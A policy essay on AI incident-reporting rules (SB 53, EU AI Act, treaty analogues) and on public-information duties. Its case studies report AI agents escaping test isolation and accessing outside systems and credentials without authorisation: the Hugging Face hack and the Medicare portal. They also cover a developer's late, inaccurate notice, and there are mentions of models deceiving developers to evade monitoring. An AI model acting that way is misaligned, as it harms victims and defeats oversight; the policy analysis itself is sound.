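Disclosure is likely to overload the public, but less likely to overload specialists. System cards can run to well over a hundred pages, and few buyers will read several of them before choosing a product. The water study suggests that delivery matters, because the suppliers with the larger improvements had to send the report to people's homes. An AI developer could send its business customers a one-page statement whenever a new test changes its view of a model's risks, and make the full report available to anyone who wants to check it. The statement would have to include instructions for the customer, such as switching off a feature or installing an update, because without them it would be no more useful than an orange alert.

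## Reporting incidents across borders

Developers can choose when to publish model reports, but incident notifications must be sent just after something goes wrong, often before anyone understands it. Governments have used such notices for decades to warn one another about disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and plane crashes. The rules for AI are much newer and were first seriously tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers.

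### From event to warning

A notification rule first has to define an incident. If the definition requires deaths or huge losses, regulators will hear nothing about the near misses that come before them. If it covers every odd output, thousands of trivial reports will delay the serious ones. The organisation where an event happened usually decides whether it fits the definition. That organisation knows the most about the event, but it also has the strongest reasons to decide that it doesn't count.

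When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter as much as how long it is. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a bank on 1 March. Its developer notices on 10 March and concludes on 20 March that the event is reportable. A three-day limit would expire on 4 March if it ran from the event, on 13 March if it ran from discovery, and on 23 March if it ran from the developer's conclusion. The developer could not meet the first deadline, and counting from its conclusion would give it a reason to investigate slowly.

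The notice also has to go to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, the victim or another government, and one of them has to decide whether to warn the public. Afterwards, someone should find out why the incident happened and tell others who could make the same mistake.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind almost every state. When a worrying outbreak occurs, national officials must ask whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always requires notice. Officials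 have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so a government can comply while taking up to three days to notify the WHO.

WHO can collect unofficial reports of outbreaks from doctors, journalists and other states without waiting for the government concerned to come forward. It must then ask that government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply. If the government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other states.

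WHO got these powers because China was late to report SARS. The severe lung disease appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in mid-November 2002. The regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report it. Chinese rules also treated outbreaks as state secrets until the health ministry announced them, which discouraged local officials from warning anyone. On 10 February 2003, WHO received an email about a strange contagious disease in Guangdong and asked Beijing about it. The ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day, 87 days after the first known case. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The revised regulations of 2005 replaced the list of three diseases with the four questions.

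### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature five months after the explosion. It applies to an accident that releases or is likely to release radioactive material, if the material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state responsible for the facility must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the nature, time and place of the accident, and then promptly supply what others need to protect themselves, such as the size of the release, the weather and the likely course of events. Each member also names a contact point for these messages.

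The convention sets no deadline in hours and doesn't define "significance", so the state with the accident decides whether it is significant and how quickly to report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium. In a 2019 paper, Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals, and probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility and no state ever sent a notice. The levels in the rest of Europe were too low to hurt anyone, so it isn't clear that the duty to notify applied.

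Neighbouring countries could measure the ruthenium and use wind data to estimate where it came from. But the victim of an AI agent may detect an intrusion and be unable to tell whose model carried it out, which makes a report from the developer more important.

### Plane crashes and near misses

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for accident investigation in Annex 13 to its founding convention. The annex covers accidents and "serious incidents". In an accident, someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is badly damaged or missing. In a serious incident, there was a high probability of an accident. The state where the event happened must notify the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured, "with a minimum of delay". For aircraft above 2,250 kg, it must also notify ICAO. The state may not delay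 the notice because some information is missing.

That state then investigates, but only to prevent further accidents, so the inquiry does not assign blame. For larger aircraft, the state sends a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, publishes a final one within 12 months. A government that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to explain how it will respond. Investigators may not release cockpit recordings or witness statements unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to future inquiries.

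ICAO also requires states to run voluntary reporting systems for smaller events. In the American system, pilots and controllers have reported their mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives a penalty if the person reported within ten days and the violation was inadvertent, but it doesn't extend this protection to crimes or accidents. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The reports can reveal hazards such as a confusing runway sign, but they can't show how common an error is, because people choose whether to report.

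### The rules for AI

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Two of the four kinds of incident are loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights, if either causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke doesn't count.

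Under its heading on stolen model weights, the statute requires a developer to report a theft only once someone is hurt, though the summary in National Law Review could suggest that theft alone is reportable. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary. New York's law will set a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours.

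In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines:

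| What the model was involved in | First report due after the developer learns of its involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers get longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack may still be spreading, while it can take time to connect a death with a model. They must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

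The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is a voluntary form with no deadline and no designated regulator to receive it. Its 29 criteria include the harm, its severity, the people affected and the AI system involved, but only seven are required for an entry to be complete. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly have done so. A regulator that adopted both terms could ask for reports of near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

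### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but wrote "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and neither side has specified which incidents would justify a message or what the message would contain, according to the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026).

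The United States and China were still setting up the channel in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let either government promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that quoted his speech directly. He also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

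Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the attack on it would have met Triolo's criterion but might not have met Chan's.

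Triolo also pointed out that each government would need a domestic system that requires its own companies to report incidents. California's law partly fills that role, since the state may pass incident reports to the federal government. But a developer can take 15 days to report an incident to the state, and Washington would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing, so news sent over the hotline could be three weeks old.

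### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, was hacked from 11 to 13 July 2026. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of two models and had not realised that its agents were responsible. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the two companies first communicated about the attack on or around 20 July, after the FBI had already been alerted. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

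OpenAI gave a more detailed account in a presentation on 5 August. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigation therefore helped OpenAI identify its own agents.

The date of "discovery" is open to argument. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that agents under test were reaching the open internet. If SB 53's reporting period began then, a report was due on 10 June, a month before the attack; if it began on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. OpenAI could reasonably reply that in May it had seen only a fault in a test environment, which had harmed nobody. This is why a separate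 duty to report near misses would be useful. A notice in June might not have prevented anything, but a regulator would have learned from it that the isolation around OpenAI's most capable models was failing.

The attack itself would count as an incident under SB 53 only through the clause on deception. The agents had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and the evaluation was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A regulator would still need to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against the company and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The law keeps individual reports confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

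The EU's Code fits better because it expressly includes cyberattacks. Its five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, gave OpenAI until 25 July to report. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public. If so, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, well within the deadline.

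But lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applied, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased model did most of the hacking. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on this. SB 53 avoids the problem by having developers state whether an incident involved internal use.

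OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research released an analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An investigator appointed by a state under Annex 13 could have followed the evidence back to May without asking the company's permission.

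### The Medicare files

On 18 June, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent opened both public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Accounts of the incident differ by a day because it was already 19 June in Australia.

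| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
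| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

The dates up to 19 September come from official emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the incident after documenting it. The company said it wanted to complete its investigation before sending a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It has conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

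The notice was inaccurate despite the delay. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of September OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed some, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The aviation rule would have required OpenAI to send what it knew in August and correct it later.

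Australia took another 14 days to tell its public. Some of that time went on confirming the weakness, but the portal was offline by 15 September. Five days of the delay passed before the signals agency heard anything, partly because the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The nuclear and health treaties reduce this risk by having each state name an office to receive urgent messages. A list of such offices for AI would cost very little, and developers could use it before any treaty existed.

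Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules would clearly have covered the incident. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, and the agent got past an Australian server's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. The Code's clause on cyberattacks fits the act, but the Commission's test requires an effect on the EU market. Even if both had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to Californian and EU authorities, not Australian ones.

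| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI aware | About 20 July; early signs by 26 May | By 12 August |
| SB 53 definition | Arguable, under the deception clause | Probably not met |
| SB 53 deadline, if it applied | 4 August | 27 August |
| EU Code definition | Met, if the Act applies to escaped test models | Doubtful without an effect on the EU |
| EU Code deadline, if it applied | 25 July | 17 August |
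| OECD framework | At least a hazard; no deadline | At least a hazard; no deadline |
| OpenAI's first reported notice to a government | By 21 July, to the Commission | 10 September, to Australia |

The US–China channel did not exist at the time of either event and had no definition to apply. A rule like WHO's, which allows 24 hours from assessment, would have required notice of the Medicare incident by about 13 August, four weeks before the email. But WHO's rule binds the state where an outbreak occurs, and Australia didn't know it had anything to report. An AI treaty would have to place the first duty to report on the developer's state, or require that state to make developers contact victims directly. Direct contact would be faster and would work even when the two governments are on bad terms.

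### The Commission's questions

In October, the EU sent large developers a first round of questions about security, outside testing and monitoring. On 6 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, including which models were involved. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, explained the second request to journalists in Lisbon. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery has no effect until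 someone discovers the incident. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records, so a duty to keep and review such records may be more useful than a shorter deadline.

Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

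### False alarms

A short deadline produces more mistakes. Suppose a developer's monitors flag 2,000 suspicious episodes in a year, of which 20 are real escapes. A one-day review recognises 18 of the real ones but also lets through 5% of the 1,980 harmless ones. The agency receives

18 + 0.05 × 1,980 = 117 notices,

and only about 15% of them are genuine. If a two-week review cuts the false alarms to 1%, the agency gets about 38 notices, nearly half of them genuine. But each arrives two weeks later. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and Metz and Stone reported that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. A notice after two weeks could have helped investigators and other possible victims, but it could not have helped anyone stop the attack.

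A confidential false alarm mainly takes up the agency staff's time, and 117 notices a year from one developer would be manageable. A public one can do much more harm. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days. The variant was real, but a health ministry elsewhere could easily have concluded that it should wait next time. An agency for AI should therefore ask for a short confidential notice within a day or so and a fuller report within two weeks, and let developers withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty.

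First notices will contain errors even when the incident is real. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that a limited set of internal data and credentials had been accessed. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that over the next two weeks the company added findings about customers' content and corrected what it had said about the attack's length and the datasets. Dubach considers the first notice right given what the company knew at the time. It let customers start checking their accounts 11 days before the detailed reconstruction came out.

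### Liability and unrepaired weaknesses

Developers also have legal reasons not to report incidents, because a prompt admission can become evidence in a lawsuit or an investigation. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but gives the developer no immunity for what it admits. Aviation's compromise would work fairly well for AI. A developer that promptly reported a near miss could avoid a fine for it, but one whose agents had broken into someone else's system would remain liable. The protection should not cover repeated failures, because a developer could then keep reporting the same sandbox flaw without fixing it.

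The argument for delaying a notice is strongest when the notice would reveal an unrepaired weakness. OpenAI's email to Australia described how its model had made the portal's server carry out instructions without a password. The risk that others would use this method justified keeping it from the public until Services Australia had closed the portal, but did not justify withholding it from the agency.

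Two deadlines would deal with this better than one. The developer would tell the victim and the responsible government office within a day of reasonably suspecting an incident, with enough technical detail for them to act. The public notice would follow once the victim had fixed the weakness or disconnected the system, or after a fixed maximum period if it had done neither. The maximum is necessary because victims also have reasons to stay silent. On 18 September, three days after the Medicare portal went offline, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote in a text message that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement.

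## Duties to inform and educate the public

Australians learned of the Medicare intrusion because their prime minister decided to tell them five days after his office found out. A public-awareness duty would leave governments less choice about whether and when to inform the public. Environmental treaties have contained such duties since the 1990s, and the newer AI rules mostly resemble the weaker clauses of those treaties.

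### Four duties and their wording

A government may have a duty to answer people's questions, publish information without being asked, educate people, or consult them before making decisions. Meeting one duty does little to meet the others. For example, a government could teach AI in every school and still refuse to disclose where its largest data centres are.

How strongly a duty to inform or educate the public binds a state depends on its exact wording. A state that "shall ensure" a result breaches the treaty if the result doesn't come about, while one that "shall endeavour" to achieve it only has to try, so a critic must prove that it didn't. If the duty applies "as appropriate", the government can judge whether it has to do anything. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information that binds more than 40 countries, mainly in Europe and Central Asia, contains both strong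 and weak wording.

| Duty | Stronger wording | Weaker wording | Council of Europe's AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests | Reply within a month, whatever the reason for asking (Aarhus) | "Promote and facilitate" access to information (UN climate convention) | Only for people whose rights a system may significantly affect |
| Publishing unasked | Warn people "immediately and without delay" (Aarhus) | "Encourage" polluting companies to inform the public (Aarhus) | "Seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system |
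| Educating | "Promote" environmental education (Aarhus) | "Cooperate in taking measures, as appropriate" (Paris Agreement) | "Encourage and promote" digital literacy |
| Consulting | Let people take part "when all options are open" (Aarhus) | "Endeavour to provide opportunities" to comment on policies (Aarhus) | "Seek to ensure" public discussion of important questions, "as appropriate" |

Even the strongest wording on education is fairly weak, because a court would struggle to decide how much the public must know before a government has met its duty. By comparison, a court can check whether an authority answered a letter within a month.

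### The Aarhus Convention

Under the Aarhus Convention, authorities must collect environmental information relevant to their work and publish a national report on the state of the environment at least every four years. They may refuse some requests for information, for example to protect defence or commercial secrets. If there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, they must give the people who may be affected any information they hold that could help those people protect themselves.

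A similar rule for AI would have treated the two OpenAI incidents differently. Hugging Face's customers could check their accounts and replace stolen credentials, so any authority that knew of the attack would have had to warn them at once. Patients could have done nothing about an intrusion into aggregate Medicare statistics, so only a fixed deadline for telling the public would have required disclosure.

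The Aarhus Convention also lets anyone complain about a government to its compliance committee, made up of nine experts who serve in a personal capacity. The committee has received roughly 200 such complaints since 2003. One of the first came from a Kazakh environmental group that had asked the state atomic company for the studies behind a plan to import radioactive waste. The company did not provide them, and the courts rejected the group's claims on procedural grounds. In 2005 the committee found that Kazakhstan had broken the convention.

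The committee cannot fine anyone, but its findings have had some effect. In 2010 it found that suing over environmental harm in the United Kingdom was prohibitively expensive. In 2013 England and Wales set a default cap of £5,000 on what an individual who lost such a case would pay the other side. The European Commission was also suing Britain over the problem, so the change was not due to the committee alone. The procedure can do little when a government no longer cares about complying. In 2021 the treaty's members voted to suspend Belarus's privileges after it shut down an environmental group called Ecohome, and Belarus left the convention the following year.

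These cases show that people use the right to complain and that some governments respond. They don't show whether the treaty has made the public better informed about the environment, because there is no similar group of countries outside the treaty for comparison.

### Biosafety and climate

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 governs trade in living genetically modified organisms and has more than 170 members. Its Article 23 combines three of the four duties. Governments "shall promote and facilitate" public awareness and education, and shall "endeavour to ensure" that these include access to information about the organisms that may be imported. They must also consult the public when deciding about such organisms and publish the results, while respecting confidential information. The duty to consult is firm, but it applies "in accordance with their respective laws and regulations", which lets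 each government decide what counts as a consultation.

Parties to the Aarhus Convention agreed in 2005 to a firmer duty, which requires public participation before anyone releases or sells a genetically modified organism. The amendment took effect only in 2025 because it needed so many ratifications. If an AI treaty left public consultation to a later amendment, the duty to consult could take as long to come into force.

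In 2003, Britain held a national debate on genetically modified crops called *GM Nation?*. Organisers held more than 600 meetings and collected about 37,000 questionnaires, in which over half of the respondents said they never wanted the crops grown in Britain. These people had chosen to take part, and an evaluation led by Tom Horlick-Jones found that the wider public was less hostile. The organisers had also recruited 77 people with no strong involvement in the subject and given them time to learn about it. On the whole, these people became more worried about the risks as they learned more. The next year, the government approved one variety of maize with conditions, and its manufacturer then gave up on selling it in Britain. The debate gives governments reason to doubt that educating the public about AI will win support for it.

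The UN climate convention of 1992 requires member countries to "promote and facilitate" education, public awareness and training, within their capacities. Article 12 of the Paris Agreement is weaker still and only calls for countries to cooperate on such measures "as appropriate". Neither the climate treaties nor the Cartagena Protocol lets members of the public file complaints.

Countries have been slow to act on these articles. *Getting every school climate-ready* (2021), a UNESCO review of the national curriculum frameworks of 100 countries, found that 47% did not mention climate change. *Predictors of public climate change awareness and risk perception around the world* (2015), by Tien Ming Lee and colleagues, analysed a survey of 119 countries from 2007 and 2008. It found that most adults in several large developing countries had never heard of climate change, sixteen years after governments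 had agreed to the convention. Worldwide, level of schooling predicted awareness better than any other factor, but this correlation concerns schooling in general and provides little evidence about awareness campaigns.

Teaching can change what people think. Danielle Lawson and colleagues, in *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (2019), compared families in coastal North Carolina whose children took a special climate course with families whose children did not. Parents of the children who took the course became more concerned about climate change, though only the children were taught. The study covered a few hundred families in one area. It supports a duty to teach specific material in schools more than it supports a duty to "promote awareness", which a government can meet by putting up posters.

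### AI literacy and AI labels

Under Article 20 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, parties are to encourage digital literacy "for all segments of the population", along with expert skills for those who manage AI risks. Article 19 covers public discussion. Neither article sets a deadline, a minimum effort or a way for the public to complain, so a government could claim to comply by citing almost any school computing course and any online consultation.

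The EU's AI-literacy duty applies directly to companies but covers fewer people. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this duty and having governments encourage companies to promote AI literacy instead. The Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, appears to be a compromise under which companies must support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a particular level of it. Under either version, a bank must consider whether its loan officers understand their software but does not have to educate loan applicants about it.

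Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a way that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties apply from August 2026, though the Omnibus amendment gave companies a few extra months to add the mark to output from systems already on the market. China has required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the file since September 2025.

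A label is useful only if people can also draw some conclusion from its absence. Suppose 30% of the images in someone's feed are AI-made, and 60% of those carry a label. Of every 100 images, 82 have no label, and 12 of those 82, or about 15%, are AI-made. Yet the reader may trust unlabelled images more than before labels existed. Labels will also be missing most often from the images that matter most, because fraudsters have a strong incentive to remove them.

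People can misread the labels that do appear. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate whether it was true or false, probably because many assumed that a machine had written the whole article. The law requires only telling people how something was made, which is much easier than telling them whether to believe it.

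### What people know about AI

Most people have heard of AI, but fewer have learned much about it. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study led by Nicole Gillespie, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but 61% had received no training or education in it.

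Awareness also varies between uses. In a 2025 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 93% of people had heard of driverless cars. Only 18% knew that AI could help assess eligibility for welfare benefits, the least-known use, even though these assessments may decide whether a poor household can pay its rent.

The evidence on risks is thinner because surveys usually measure whether people are worried and seldom test what they know. In another Pew survey from 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell AI-made content from human work. These answers show that people would welcome information, but not which facts they lack. The surveys also predate the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed the answers. An agency could ask the same ten factual questions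 in every member country each year, such as whether any law requires a developer to report a cyberattack by its model. Governments would then have a measure of whether their awareness programmes worked, which the climate articles never provided.

### An international body as a public source

Such programmes need a source of facts that people have reason to trust. The UN's scientific panel on AI has the clearest mandate to provide those facts internationally. It has a different way of earning trust from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for the UN since 1988. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before moving to an American think tank, describes how the two panels differ in structure in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

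| | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the working rules | The panel's own leadership | Member governments |
| Who approves the summary | The panel | Governments, line by line |
| Time per cycle | One year | Six to seven years |
| Members' interests | Disclosed to the UN; not public as of July 2026 | Confidential; a standing committee reviews them |

Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the result, since a minister can't easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegates accepted. It also gives governments a chance to remove what they dislike. In 2014, delegates approving an IPCC summary removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the grouping could have affected negotiations over which countries should cut emissions most. The figures stayed in the full report, which governments don't rewrite, but far fewer people read the full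 report than the summary.

Governments gave the AI panel more freedom. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding it, while richer ones firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution was vague and left the panel to write its own rules. A panel without government editors can report an unwelcome finding within months, but it also has to show on its own that nobody else influenced the finding.

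The conflict-of-interest rules in the founding resolution of the UN's scientific panel on AI became stricter during negotiation. An early draft (United Nations, 2025) "encourages" candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest, while a later one (United Nations, 2025) "requires" them to do so, both at nomination and throughout their term. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), kept the requirement but did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also encourages voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", without specifying whether this covers only donors' names or also the amounts.

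The UN Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It gave no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from help in kind, and the panel had published no declarations of individual members' interests. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a week after the report, objected to these omissions but stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. It recommended that the panel disclose interests in as much detail as the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. It also recommended a standing committee on conflicts and rules on when members must step aside.

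They also criticised how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handles disagreement. Its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disputes, but its report presents one broad consensus. The panel describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous", and expects no member to endorse every point. Readers therefore know that some of the 40 members disagree with something, but can't tell who, how many or about what. One-paragraph minority opinions would fix this with little extra work.

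The UN's published answer on independence predates the criticism. In its *FAQ*, which was online before the report appeared, the UN points out that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity. The secretariat supports the panel without directing its science, and the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". This partly answers Tucker and colleagues, who had found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's work, but it doesn't answer their request to see the declarations. The secretariat is also contentious, as Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to entrust it to the UN's technology office and preferred to draw on several agencies. According to the FAQ, that office coordinates the secretariat, with members from two other agencies.

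The dispute grew sharper in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A financial tie does not show that anyone changed a finding. But if the declarations had been public when the panel first met in March, readers could have judged the ties for themselves then, and the article would have revealed little new.

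Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, by Oweke's count, and governments have raised doubts beyond these industry ties. The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members, as Inquirer reported. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Ukraine was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Published declarations would help with both kinds of doubt, though a form that lists shares and salaries may not reveal pressure from a member's home government.

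In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is itself political, however carefully a panel weighs the evidence. He is right, and no declaration can settle this objection, but the panel could respond by explaining how it chose its topics. The IPCC's governments make these choices openly when they agree on a report's outline.

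The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has to reach people before they can trust it. The summary of its *Preliminary Report* came out in all six official UN languages, but the full text came out only in English and French. People who read only Arabic or Spanish, for example, could read the conclusions but not the evidence behind them.

### The case for informing the public, and the objections

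People who may be harmed by a technology have some claim to know about it, even if they can't make it safer. Voters can't consent to a risk, or refuse it, if nobody has told them it exists. Information also helps them put pressure on a reluctant government, as the Kazakh group did. The most practical reason to inform people is to help them prepare for emergencies. In 2018 Sweden sent every household a brochure on what to do in a crisis, with advice on storing water, keeping warm without electricity and recognising false information. Much of this advice would also help after a cyberattack by an AI agent, because households can prepare for a power cut without knowing what will cause it.

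Governments can abuse a duty to educate. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on how to survive a nuclear attack at home. Critics thought it made nuclear war look survivable, and the historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*. His reply could circulate because Britain was a democracy. A government that censors its press could meet a treaty duty to "educate" the public about AI by funding propaganda. Negotiators can reduce this danger by tying education to the right to ask questions and by having the agency publish its own material directly, but they can't remove it, because a government that blocks websites can block the agency's too.

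Others fear that talk of danger will frighten people without doing any good. In September 2026, after a former Anthropic employee claimed that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone within the decade, several panel members criticised such language. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Joëlle Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She is an executive at Google DeepMind, which is relevant to weighing her view but doesn't make it wrong. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, wanted a calm discussion that included the uncertainty and severity of the risks.

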